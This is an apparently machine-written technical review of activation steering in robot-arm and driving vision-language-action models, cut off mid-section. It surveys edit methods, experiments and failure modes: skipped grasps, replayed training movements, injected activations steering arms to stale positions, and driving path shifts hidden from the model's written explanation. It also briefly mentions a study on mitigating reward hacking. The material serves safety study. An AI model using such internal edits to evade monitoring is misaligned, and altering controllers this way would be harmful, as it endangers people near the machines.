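# Risks of Intervening on Internal Activations in Safety-Critical Control Systems

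## What does it mean to change a controller's behavior from the inside?

A controller is the part of a machine that computes what the machine does next. In some robots, the controller is now a neural network, which computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Anyone with access to those numbers can alter them while the network runs, which changes how the robot moves without retraining the network or giving it a new instruction. Researchers developed this technique, called activation steering, on language models, where a bad edit immediately produces bad text rather than the physical movement it would produce in a robot arm or a car.

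### The feedback loop

In nearly all automatic control, sensors measure a physical system, which control engineers call the plant. A controller turns the measurement into a command, and actuators such as motors, valves or brakes carry it out. The plant responds, and the sensors measure it again. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command changes the next measurement. In cruise control, for example, the controller compares the measured speed with the chosen one and opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall. The ratio of throttle opening to shortfall is the controller's gain. A closed loop corrects many small errors, since the effect of a slightly wrong command shows up in the next measurement and the next command can compensate. It can also magnify errors if the correction is too strong or too late.

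Digital controllers work in steps, and the number of steps per second is the sampling rate. Between samples, the controller acts on old information, which matters much more for a drone than for a ship.

A control system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Flight controls, car brakes and insulin pumps all qualify. The label depends on how a system is used, so a robot arm that harmlessly moves toys across a laboratory bench becomes safety-critical when it works beside a patient. The definition of failure is also widening. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, note that robot safety has traditionally meant collision avoidance, force limits and stability, and argue that a home robot must also handle hot surfaces and sharp objects sensibly.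 Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, built a test of this broader kind of safety, in which an arm has to pick a banana rather than a metal fork for a blender, a choice that force limits can't enforce.

### How a vision-language-action model produces a command

Most experiments on steered robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. An encoder first converts the images, the words and, in some models, the robot's joint readings into a sequence of vectors, one for each patch of image or piece of text. A stack of layers then processes them. If h stands for the vectors at one point in the stack and T for a layer, then

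hₖ₊₁ = Tₖ₊₁(hₖ)

Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so anything added at layer 5 carries forward to all later layers. Most internal edits act on the residual stream.

At the output end Buurmeijer and colleagues distinguish two designs. OpenVLA, an open-source model, predicts its actions as tokens, one after another, the way a chatbot predicts words, and a decoder turns the tokens into robot commands. The other design adds a second network, the action expert, to the vision-language backbone. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 both have one, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes. In training, the action expert receives a blend of a real movement x₁ and random noise x₀,

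xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

and learns to predict the velocity, x₁ − x₀, that leads from the noise to the movement. When the robot is running, the expert starts from fresh noise and follows its own predicted velocity in a handful of small steps until it arrives at a movement. Its only knowledge of the scene and the instruction comes through the backbone's vectors, so an edit to the backbone changes what the expert has to work with.

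A VLA usually outputs a chunk, a short sequence of future movements. In Swann and colleagues' simulations, the arm executed five steps of each chunk before π0.5 received a new camera image, so the model could not use new images to correct the movement during those steps. VLAs are also slow by the standards of control engineering. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that OpenVLA took about 0.2 seconds per control step on ten simulated tasks, or roughly five commands a second.

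For this reason, a conventional servo loop usually runs beneath the VLA. The network outputs a target, such as "move the gripper two centimeters down", and the servo loop reads the joint sensors hundreds of times a second or more and adjusts the motors until the arm gets there. Driving models similarly output waypoints for the car to follow. An internal edit therefore acts on the slow outer loop, changing the targets that the servo loop receives. The servo loop will track those targets accurately even if they are bad.

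### Four kinds of internal edit

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a test suite for steering methods in language models, defines inference-time steering as intervening on activations during the forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) without updating the model's parameters. Nearly all published methods reduce to four operations.

Adding a vector is the commonest:

h' = h + αv

Here v is a direction and α sets the size of the push along it, which stays the same regardless of what the cameras show. Swann and colleagues add this push at every token position and again at each of the action expert's small steps, so the same α is applied many times in producing a single movement. In Buurmeijer and colleagues' variant, the size of the push depends on the current input and is zero when the feature is already in the desired range.

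Clamping holds chosen neurons or features at a constant c:

hᵢ' = c

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) clamped clusters of 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA, with themes such as "fast" and "slow", to a fixed value c. Each neuron i in such a layer adds its activation aᵢ times a fixed vector wᵢ to the layer's output, so clamping a set of neurons shifts that output by the sum of (c − aᵢ)wᵢ over the set. Each neuron's contribution to the shift is proportional to how far its activation was from c. Unlike adding a vector, clamping also stops the neuron from varying with the scene, so any information it carried about the scene is lost while the clamp holds.

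Scaling multiplies an activation by a factor s:

hᵢ' = s hᵢ

Scaling a feature by a factor above 1 amplifies it, a factor below 1 weakens it, and 0 deletes it. Scaling cannot activate a feature that is at zero, so it is gentler than clamping in scenes where the feature should be inactive. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) extends scaling from single features to the whole vector h, which it multiplies by the matrix M = (1 − β)I + βC. The identity matrix I leaves h unchanged, C passes some directions and damps others, and β sets how much each matrix contributes.

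The last operation replaces the activations with a vector r recorded on some other occasion:

h' = r

Le Fil Robotique's *Toutes les caractéristiques ne se valent pas* (2026) reports that researchers at Case Western Reserve University injected activations from one task into π0.5's action expert. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes a milder method that uses stored earlier hidden states to correct the current one when the instruction is not in English, and only at steps where the action depends heavily on language. Full replacement is the bluntest of the four operations because it discards everything the overwritten vector held about the present scene, so the robot acts in part on a situation that no longer exists.

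### Where the directions come from

The simplest way to find v is to record activations from runs that show some behavior and from runs that do not, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) used such a vector to make a navigation model reason more often before acting. The vector raised the frequency of reasoning from about 3% to as much as 100%, while random vectors never took it above 3%. This is good evidence that the effect depended on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the activations. Linear probes also need labeled examples. A probe estimates a quantity, such as the gripper's height, as wᵀh + b, and the fitted w can serve as a steering direction. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that probes could read the gripper's position from four VLAs very well, with R² (the share of the variation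 that the probe accounts for) between 0.81 and 1.00. The probes were markedly worse at predicting the robot's upcoming movements, which are what a steering direction has to change. The probes in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) were fitted to standardized activations, so each direction had to be converted back to the model's own scale before it could be added.

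Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without labels. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a VLA represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a dictionary of directions. Swann and colleagues allowed 100 active entries out of 2,048 in the backbone of π0.5. People then had to name these entries, called features, by watching the episodes in which each one was strongest. Feature 128, for example, was active when the gripper hung above an object it was about to grasp. The researchers could interpret 95 of the 120 features they sampled, but their classifier attributed about 98% of the features in one layer to memorized training episodes rather than general skills. Häon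 and colleagues avoided SAEs because SAEs need a lot of training data, which is scarce in robotics. They worked with single neurons instead and labeled each by the vocabulary words closest to its vector wᵢ. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that such neurons steer language models about as well as trained methods do.

All of these methods rely on the idea that a network stores a concept as a direction and its intensity as a length. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives reason to doubt it. He trained a single vector that steered language models toward four different tasks at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each worked for one task but steered toward an unrelated one when added together. VLAs may well behave the same way, since many of them contain a language model.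 If they do, changing α can change which behavior the vector produces as well as how strong it is, and a test at one strength is weak evidence of what will happen at another.

### Why anyone would want to

Retraining and constraint layers are two established alternatives to intervening on activations. Retraining adjusts the network's weights using new demonstrations or corrections until the behavior changes. A constraint layer leaves the network unchanged and checks or corrects its commands before they reach the actuators.

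An internal edit is quick compared with retraining. Buurmeijer and colleagues measured about 1% extra computing time for theirs. Another method that leaves the weights unchanged, which draws 100 candidate movements and picks the one that best fits the constraint, added 583%. An edit is also reversible in the sense that setting α to zero restores the original network. But as the same researchers point out, a later intervention cannot undo an action the robot has already carried out, such as tipping over a mug.

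The third attraction, that steering needs no new training data, is true with qualifications. Häon and colleagues chose their neurons without demonstrations, rewards or trial runs. But their physical arm, a UR5, was not in the model's training data, so they first had to fine-tune the model on 75 demonstrations of one task and 120 of another. They built into these demonstrations the differences in height and speed that they later steered. Buurmeijer and colleagues also needed labeled data to fit their probes, though they could reuse the 50 runs of the unmodified policy that served as a baseline. Steering removes the need to collect demonstrations of the corrected behavior, which is most of the cost in a working warehouse.

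### Is anyone using it?

A search of published material on robots and driving, up to early December 2026, found no vehicle or industrial machine in service whose controller is known to use internal edits. The search did not cover aircraft or medical devices. Manufacturers have no general duty to publish such details, so some could be using internal edits without having announced it.

The closest thing to an industrial product is Gravity Control, which the warehouse-robot maker Geek+ announced in October 2026. According to ITBear's *颠覆传统重训模式！极智嘉发布 Gravity Control因果干预模型，自然语言直接纠偏* (2026), it uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find features in a frozen vision-language-action model (VLA), amplifies or suppresses them one at a time, and keeps those that change the intended part of the action without also changing the rest. An operator can say something like "grasp a little deeper". A separate vision-language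 model looks up the matching feature in a table and applies the edit, and a gate limits the edit's strength. Geek+ reports that success on a set of unfamiliar real-robot tasks rose from 17.5% to 87.5%. On one of them, picking up a piece of bread that lay crosswise, it rose from 5% to 95%.

These figures are the company's own and come from tests in simulation and on physical robots, not at a customer's site. 新智元's *一块面包，就让全球机器人集体破防？* (2026), an enthusiastic article on the same product, mentions more than 1,700 projects in over 40 countries, but that number covers Geek+'s whole business. According to the article, the method can only rescue a skill the robot already has. Geek+ (2026) still spoke of a "transition from lab prototypes to industrial productivity" when it presented the wider Gravity framework in July.

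Geek+ claims that features in the language layers mostly describe the scene and that only features in the action expert control movement. But Swann and colleagues changed a simulated arm's behavior by steering features in π0.5's backbone, including feature 128. The two teams may have used different criteria for what counts as control.

Work on driving is even more recent. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (August 2026) reports no known earlier attempt to steer attention in such a model. Its method uses a separate detector to locate road users and biases the model's attention toward the matching parts of the image, within a fixed bound. After any fault, the model returns to its normal attention. The output differed detectably from an unsteered control at every setting, but the paper does not claim that the difference was large. The navigation study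 ran more than 40 trials on real robots across eight scenes, in which a human operator watched the robot and switched on the edit only after the robot had gone wrong. Buurmeijer and colleagues, whose hardware results are among the strongest so far, write that safety-critical use would first need principled guarantees and bounds on what such edits do.

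## What happened when researchers steered robots this way?

Most of the evidence comes from robot arms that pick up and put down small objects. A few were real, and most of the others were simulated in LIBERO, which has suites of tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. The edits often changed how the robot moved, though not always as the researchers wanted. How well the robot tolerated the edits depended heavily on which part of the network the researchers changed.

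### Speed and height

Häon and colleagues tried to control how fast and how high a robot arm moves. In simulation, they clamped their "fast" or "slow" OpenVLA neurons at values from 2 to 20 and ran each setting ten times on each of ten long tasks. The gripper moved an average of 27.73% farther with the "fast" neurons clamped than with the "slow" ones, and up to 148.54% farther in the most responsive setting. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes (the difference between two conditions divided by the spread of the data) ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one comparison the effect was tiny and apparently reversed. The average also compares the two edits with each other, so it doesn't show how much "fast" sped the arm up or how much "slow" slowed it down.

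Steering "up" neurons in the later half of the network shifted the gripper about twelve times as far as steering "up" neurons in the earlier half.

The same team then tested the UR5 arm running π0-FAST, a version of Physical Intelligence's π0 model that outputs actions as tokens. They clamped six neurons at 10 and recorded how high the arm lifted a toy penguin on its way to a basket, with 10 rollouts per condition. Clamping the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths. Clamping the "high" neurons produced paths like those of the unedited model, and the researchers suggest this may be because the model already treats its normal path as high. Clamping six randomly chosen neurons made little difference, which is some evidence that the meaning of the "low" neurons mattered. Adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than clamping.

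In the speed test, steering toward "slow" lowered the commanded speed, while steering toward "fast" again resembled no intervention. However, the arm never moved at the slow speed. At each step, the researchers computed a command for every condition from the same camera images, then executed only the unedited one. Every condition therefore had identical inputs, which made the comparison clean, but there was no feedback loop because the edited commands never affected the arm's movement or the images that followed. It is unknown whether a slowed arm would have grasped the toy seal and reached the plate.

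The neuron clusters also mixed in concepts beyond the ones they were named for. The team built the "slow" cluster by searching for neurons close to the words "slow" and "safe", and the "fast" cluster by searching for neurons close to "fast" and "risk". One of the six "low" neurons had "high" as its second-closest word. Häon and colleagues warn that a cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks. They published heights and speeds but not how often the robot completed the task, so readers can't tell from the results whether a slow arm was moving carefully or was stuck.

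The method worked less well on another robot. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, adapted it to a Mobile ALOHA, a research robot with a different kind of arm, and clamped "red" or "yellow" neurons to send the arm toward chips of that color. Over 10 rollouts per condition, the results were noisy and overlapped with those for random neurons. Naming the color in the instruction worked clearly better, the reverse of what Häon and colleagues found for height and speed. One important difference between the tests is that color selects a target, while height adjusts a movement. The UR5's training demonstrations also contained the heights and speeds that the edits were supposed to bring out. Jin and colleagues conclude that a neuron's closeness to a word is only an indirect guide to its effect on movement, and they do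 not regard their result as a refutation.

The researchers' own method, which scales SAE features, produced a small, controlled change in height in simulation. They multiplied one feature in π0.5's action expert by 1.5 while the arm put a bowl on a stove. The bowl's highest point rose by an average of 0.945 cm over 30 starting positions (95% confidence interval 0.431 to 1.458 cm), and task success did not reliably change. Doubling the feature raised the bowl by less, only 0.594 cm. Deleting the feature reduced the lift by 14 cm and made all 30 attempts fail.

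As a control, the researchers amplified a random feature by the same factor. The bowl's highest point was 2.244 cm lower than with the chosen feature, which implies that the random edit lowered it by about 1.3 cm compared with no edit. The random edit therefore moved the bowl more than the intended one did, and in the opposite direction. Amplifying a second feature while the arm lifted a milk carton worked better than no edit, but no better than amplifying a random feature. The first feature also failed to raise the bowl when the researchers replaced the instruction with an unrelated one. It could adjust a lift that the task already called for, but there was no sign that it could produce one by itself.

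### Skipped grasps and replayed movements

Swann and colleagues steered features that correspond to phases of a task, from the tenth time step until the end of the rollout. Steering feature 128, which corresponds to a gripper poised above its target, made the simulated arm approach the object and then hover without picking it up. This happened in all three tasks they tried: moving a bowl, putting a moka pot on a stove and putting a can of soup in a basket.

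Another feature, 1902, is normally active while the arm carries an object toward its destination. When researchers added this feature, the arm skipped the grasp in all three tasks and went directly to the destination. In the soup task, the arm hit the basket and pushed it aside.

Both outcomes fit the labels the researchers gave the features beforehand. A plausible explanation is that the edit held the network in the state for one phase of the task, and the later layers produced the movements for that phase whether or not the earlier movements had happened. Knowing the correct label was not enough to predict the collision, which also depended on where the basket stood and on what an arm does when it "delivers" something it never picked up. An engineer would have to work out such consequences separately for each scene.

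Many other features with clear labels had little or no predictable effect when Swann and colleagues steered them. One reason, according to *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), which builds an SAE into a driving model, is that a feature can be strongly active in a scene without contributing to the path the model selects. Observing when a feature turns on therefore doesn't reliably show what changing it would do.

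Another difficulty is that most features in the tested models appear to be memorized rather than general. Swann and colleagues labeled 30 features by hand as general or memorized, then fitted a classifier to four statistics: how many times a feature switches on in an episode, the share of episodes in which it appears, how strong it gets and how long it stays on. In π0.5 trained on LIBERO, the classifier labeled an average of 97% of features as memorized across four backbone layers. The share was 89% for a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a much more varied collection of real-robot recordings, and over 99% for OpenVLA trained on only ten tasks.

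These percentages are probably too high. A feature for the arm's resting position appeared in 73% of episodes, but the classifier counted it as memorized because it switched on only once in each. The classifier made the same mistake with a feature for grasping lids, which responded to many kinds of lid but looked rare because few recordings involved lids. The trend across datasets is more trustworthy than the absolute figures, and it favors varied training data.

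When the researchers steered memorized features, the arm sometimes drifted in a fixed direction and sometimes seemed to replay a movement from training. No one has tried this on a physical robot, but a replayed movement would be dangerous whenever the scene differs from the one where the robot learned it.

In *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, Khan, Boskov and colleagues studied a simpler behavior. They made a simulated arm open its gripper more often while it put a carrot on a plate. Notably, this worked with an SAE that someone else had trained on an ordinary language model. But steering the SAE's most influential feature also changed many others, weakly and persistently, and the researchers tested only one task. They measured how much the gripper opened but not whether it opened at a sensible moment, which matters because the arm drops the carrot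 if the gripper opens before reaching the plate.

### How much editing the arm tolerated

However, Swann and colleagues observed that π0.5 kept behaving purposefully even under strong edits. The arm approached relevant objects, tried to grasp them or started another part of the task, and rarely moved at random. This suggests that a modest error in an edit won't necessarily make a robot move erratically. It also means that a misdirected robot can look competent to someone watching it.

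Jin and colleagues tested the limits of this tolerance. They located the turning points in the gripper's path, grouped them into recurring events such as grasps and releases, and ranked features by how sharply their activation changed at those events. They then deleted one feature at a time for a whole rollout and compared the result with that of deleting a random feature. The table gives success rates averaged over four LIBERO suites and over several features of each kind.

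| Where the feature was deleted | No edit | Event-aligned feature | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 70.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 89.3% |

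Changing the backbone's activations had little effect, while changing the action expert's nearly always caused failure. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture. The action expert reads the backbone through attention, which mixes many vectors and dilutes a change to any one feature, whereas its own activations feed directly into the movement. The two features that Swann and colleagues steered in detail were both in the backbone, so their remark about robustness may not apply to edits closer to the motors.

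Even in the action expert, the averages for random features hide some serious failures. The drop from 96.4% to 73.0% in layer 5 is roughly what would result if one random feature in four stopped the robot completely and the other three had no effect. Someone who tested only two or three features could easily miss a harmful one.

Deleting 16 random features from the backbone's first layer also caused failures, cutting success on one suite from 97.8% to 8%. All ten tasks in that suite use the same objects in the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. The arm still moved coherently but often did the wrong task. Force limits or a check for erratic motion would probably not have caught this failure, because the motion was normal.

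Adjusting an edit's strength and duration gave researchers some control over the damage, but only coarsely. As Jin and colleagues gradually weakened a feature in the action expert, the success rate stayed near normal and then collapsed within a narrow range of settings. They describe this as more like a switch than a dial, and warn that a slightly excessive setting could make a real robot's arm unstable. To test duration, they chose 12 tasks and used only starting positions from which the unedited policy succeeded. Deleting a feature for the whole rollout cut success from 100% to 16.7%. Deleting it for 30 steps cut success to 71.1% just before the task's normal end and to 58.3% earlier in the task. Deleting it for only 10 steps cut success to 83.9%. A brief edit is therefore safer than one left on, but its timing matters, and an operator would have to know which moments are sensitive.

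Part of the damage came simply from disturbing the network. In one comparison, suppressing a chosen feature in the last layer of the action expert reduced the success rate from 99% to 77%. A push of the same size in a random direction reduced it to 89%, so the choice of feature accounted for a bit more than half of the loss.

Adding a large fixed vector was worse. Jin and colleagues added a feature's direction to OpenVLA's activations at a strength of 150, the value they attribute to Swann and colleagues. The added vector was 1.54 times as long as the activation vector it modified. Success on ten tasks fell to zero, compared with 52% when they added a random vector of the same length. In the example they show, the arm swung far from the objects and then slowly locked into that pose. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that VLAs in general stay purposeful under strong edits, although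 the two teams studied different models and layers.

An edit can also change a robot's path without making the task fail. Jin and colleagues compared edited and unedited OpenVLA runs from the same starting position. In pairs where both runs succeeded, deleting an event-aligned feature still moved the gripper's path by 4.47 cm on average, and deleting a random one moved it by 1.84 cm. A 4 cm detour is harmless over an empty table but could cause a collision beside a glass or a person's hand, and the success rate would not reflect that collision unless it made the task fail.

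The same researchers used only mild suppression on their physical arm, because strong edits had caused collapses in simulation and could produce large movements that endangered the robot and people nearby. The arm was instructed to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing features in the last layer of the action expert left the arm farther from the correct chips, and stronger suppression increased the distance. Results for earlier layers were noisier. The arm had no violent failures partly because the suppression was mild, so these tests provide little evidence about what a badly set edit would do to real hardware.

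### Steered driving models

Studies of driving have so far measured the paths that models plan, not how a car drives. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* used 50 synthetic lane-change scenes and Alpamayo-R1, a model that writes a short explanation of the situation and then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. At the maximum permitted strength, steering the model's attention toward a vehicle ahead moved the planned path by about 17 cm on average. The largest sideways shift in any scene was about 140 cm, a large distance in a lane three to four meters wide.

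The direction of the shift is more troubling than its average size, because the path tended to move toward the other vehicle while that vehicle remained ahead. The researchers propose the technique as a way to direct a model's attention to safety-critical road users, which a designer might expect to keep the car farther away from them. The edit evidently made the vehicle more prominent without specifying how the planner should respond to it, and the researchers do not claim that the new paths are better driving.

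A bad edit could be hard to notice. Alpamayo-R1 plans partly at random, and in three scenes that the researchers ran repeatedly, two unedited plans for the same scene differed by 3.23 meters on average, about 30 times the effect of the edit. The researchers could isolate that effect only by giving the edited and unedited runs the same random seed, which is possible in a laboratory but not when reviewing ordinary driving logs. The model's written explanation also never changed, because different code produces the text and the edit did not reach it. Anyone relying on the explanation to monitor the car would not have noticed that the planned path had moved.

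In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) steered a smaller planner that has a single front camera and no language model. The planner proposes several paths, scores them and selects the best. The researchers trained SAEs on the single vector where the planner combines the image with the route instruction and the car's recent motion. Raising or lowering single features produced steady changes in sideways position, curvature and braking, with no reversals as the strength increased. This is more orderly than the bowl-lifting result, where doubling the feature gave less lift than multiplying it by 1.5. But the test was favorable, because the researchers steered each feature in the scenes where it was already most active.

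Their analysis also gives a reason to label features cautiously. The camera image, alone or in combination with the other inputs, accounted for only about a third of the variation in the features. The rest came from the route instruction and the car's recent motion. Some features responded when the researchers changed a traffic light or stop sign in the image. Others that look like "braking" may mostly record that the car has been slowing down, and raising one of those would not be the same as making the planner more responsive to red lights.

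A brief search for similar experiments on walking robots found none. It did not extend to drones or aircraft.

### What the experiments left out

None of the arm studies reports contact forces. Häon and colleagues recorded height and displacement, Swann and colleagues recorded paths and video, and Jin and colleagues recorded task success, lift, path deviation and distance to the chips. The collision with the basket is known only because the researchers described that rollout. They did not measure how hard the arm hit it, or count how often edited arms struck things compared with unedited ones. The studies also don't count near misses, which would require measuring the smallest distance between the arm and everything it was not supposed to touch. For a robot working next to people, these figures would matter more than the success rate.

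The experiments were also short. Jin and colleagues limited each rollout on their physical arm to 300 control steps at 30 steps per second, or 10 seconds. Nobody left an edit on for a working day while the lighting changed, the gripper wore down or the objects got heavier, so there is no evidence on whether a safe setting stays safe over that time. The number of attempts was also small. With the bowl feature doubled, the arm succeeded in all 30 attempts, but that result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. At that rate, a warehouse arm that makes one pick every ten seconds would fail about 34 times an hour.

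## Why does an internal edit change more than was intended?

An internal edit reaches the motors only through the rest of the network. Suppose someone adds a push αv to an activation vector h. If the push is small, the change in the robot's command is roughly

Δa ≈ α J(h) v

Here Δa lists the changes in every part of the command, such as the gripper's height, rotation and opening. The Jacobian J(h) gives how strongly each part of the command responds to each activation. Someone who picks the edit v because it raises the gripper has checked only one entry of Δa, usually in a few scenes. The other entries change too, unless their sensitivity to v is zero. J also depends on h, so the same edit has different effects in different scenes, and the formula is inaccurate for large edits.

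### Features that share neurons

Superposition means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes it as a leading explanation for neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things.

Side effects are hard to avoid when feature directions overlap. A layer with d coordinates has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if the network uses more than d, some must overlap. If later layers compute feature j by projecting the activation onto a direction uⱼ, adding αv to the activation changes the result by α(uⱼ · v), even when the edit was meant for a different feature.

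A large edit can change unrelated features even when their directions overlap only slightly with the edit's. OpenVLA's layers have 4,096 coordinates, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 1/64. The vector that Jin and colleagues added to OpenVLA was 1.54 times as long as the activation vector itself. If the directions were random, it would have shifted the reading of a typical unrelated feature by about one and a half times the original activation's contribution. Real features aren't random, and related ones probably overlap more.

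*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* provides the best evidence that SAEs can separate overlapping features in a VLA. The researchers trained their SAE on each token's vector separately and kept a feature's name only if it still described the feature in new episodes. They then clamped single named features in OpenVLA. For 12 of 14 kinds of motion, the share of time steps in which the arm moved in the named way rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random features of equal magnitude did not steer the arm. This measure covers only the named motion, so it does not show what else changed.

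A concept can also be spread across several features, so deleting one of them may have no effect. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, deleted single features in five VLAs. The share of deletions that didn't affect success ranged from 28% in SmolVLA, which has 450 million parameters, to 92% in OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements instead of tokens. In the action pathways of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, 40% or more of the deletions cut the success rate by at least 50 percentage points at most depths. At almost every layer of the other three models, fewer than 10% of deletions had an effect that large. A harmless deletion in one model is therefore weak evidence that a similar deletion would be harmless in another.

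### Directions that do more than one job

Even a well-isolated feature can have different effects in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual SAE features, each in many prompts, from a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and recorded how the model's next-word scores changed. Few features always pushed the scores in one direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects in only a few directions. Features involved in operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly had scattered effects, as one would expect when the output depends on which word the model copies.

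A robot feature for "gripper above the object it is about to grasp" resembles a copying feature in this respect, because the right movement depends on where the object is. This comparison is an inference, but it fits the hovering and skipped grasps that Swann and colleagues observed.

Grant and colleagues found a more troublesome mixture, in which the same activations encoded both what the robot should do and where it should do it. They recorded π0.5's activations while it performed task A. Then they gave it task B in a different scene and replaced the activations in the last two layers of its action expert with the recorded ones at every time step. The arm followed A's trajectory in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, heading for the places where A's objects had been, and success at task B fell to 2.6%. If the recording had represented task A in general terms, the arm should have reached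 for a suitable object in the new scene.

The 99.6% comes from comparing the direction of each movement with the two original runs. A comparison of whole path shapes in a sample of 338 episodes found that 87.0% were closer to task A. The result also depended on the model. Overwriting reduced success at task B to 5% or less in all five VLAs, but SmolVLA followed task A in only 52.1% of episodes. GR00T did so in 57.0% of episodes, excluding near-ties, and in 6.7% on a measure based on the gripper's velocity. Injecting a recording therefore reliably prevented the robot from doing its intended task, but reliably produced the other task only in some models.

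Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a UR10e, an industrial arm, after fine-tuning π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. With the block-stacking recording injected, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 rollouts in which it was instructed to put a plush toy in a bowl. With the recordings swapped, it reached for the toy every time and completed the sequence in 18 of 26 rollouts. Most of the others failed because the arm didn't grasp the soft toy. Without injection, the arm did the wrong task in none of 49 rollouts. With random vectors of the same length injected, it did so in one of 48.

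The researchers then moved the object 10–15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position, where it closed its gripper on empty air or picked up another block if one was there. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong color order. The unedited policy reached for the moved object correctly, so the injected activations made the arm ignore the object's new position. Injecting a recording to make the arm stack blocks therefore also specifies the positions it moves to, and a person's hand could be in one of them.

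These tests used full replacement, so a modest steering vector would presumably carry over less. The hardware tests covered only one model and one pair of tasks. The study also did not establish whether the positions were fixed relative to the room or to the rest of the scene, which would matter on a mobile robot.

Another experiment in the same study shows that an edit can be much more selective. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added a single direction to an early layer of π0.5's language backbone. The simulated robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 for the filler alone, 6 for a random direction and 139 for the true instruction. The edit supplied the goal, and the action expert could still adapt its movements to the scene. The same method failed completely in SmolVLA, where the signal differs from one word position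 to the next. The study did not test whether the edit could override a real instruction for a different task.

### Activations unlike any seen in training

Training exposes each layer to a limited range of activation patterns, and later layers learn to handle only those. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models these patterns as a curved surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of possible activations. A steering vector moves the activation in a straight line, so a strong enough push takes it off the surface. The paper assumes that the remaining layers decode the activation less reliably the farther it is from the surface.

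Clamping can have the same effect at moderate values. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) expresses the size of a clamp as λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where v is the clamped value, m is a reference value and Δ sets the scale. By this measure, holding an activation at zero and holding it at its average are edits of different sizes, so deletion isn't necessarily neutral. Zero is a normal value for an SAE feature, which is inactive most of the time, but an ordinary neuron may hardly ever be at zero.

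Grant and colleagues measured how unfamiliar their injected activations were by their distance from the center of the normal ones, accounting for how much activations normally vary in each direction. In the first of the two overwritten layers, the average distance was 46.9 for injected activations and 18.0 for normal activations from new samples. Only 0.4% of the injected activations fell within the range that held 95% of the normal samples. Part of this gap arose because the recordings came from tasks outside the reference set. With those tasks added to the set, the distances were 32.9 for injected activations and 20.0 for normal ones.

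The direction of the edit also affected what the robot did. Random vectors of the same length pushed activations at least as far from normal, but they moved the arm toward task A no more often than chance. They mainly left it unable to do anything useful. In one set of 200 episodes, success fell from 95% to 30% on one suite and from 92% to 0% on another, and the physical arm moved incoherently. An unfamiliar activation can therefore make the robot either perform the wrong task confidently or move aimlessly. A monitor that measures only distance from normal would flag both but could not tell them apart.

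One response is to edit less often. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) argues for capping, which changes an activation only when it drifts past a limit, on the grounds that small, occasional edits are less likely to leave the familiar region. This argument doesn't account for timing in a robot, where an activation may drift past its limit just when the arm tolerates the least interference, such as during a grasp.

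### Later layers that cancel or amplify the edit

An edit changes what later layers do. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often restored some of it, especially early in the network.

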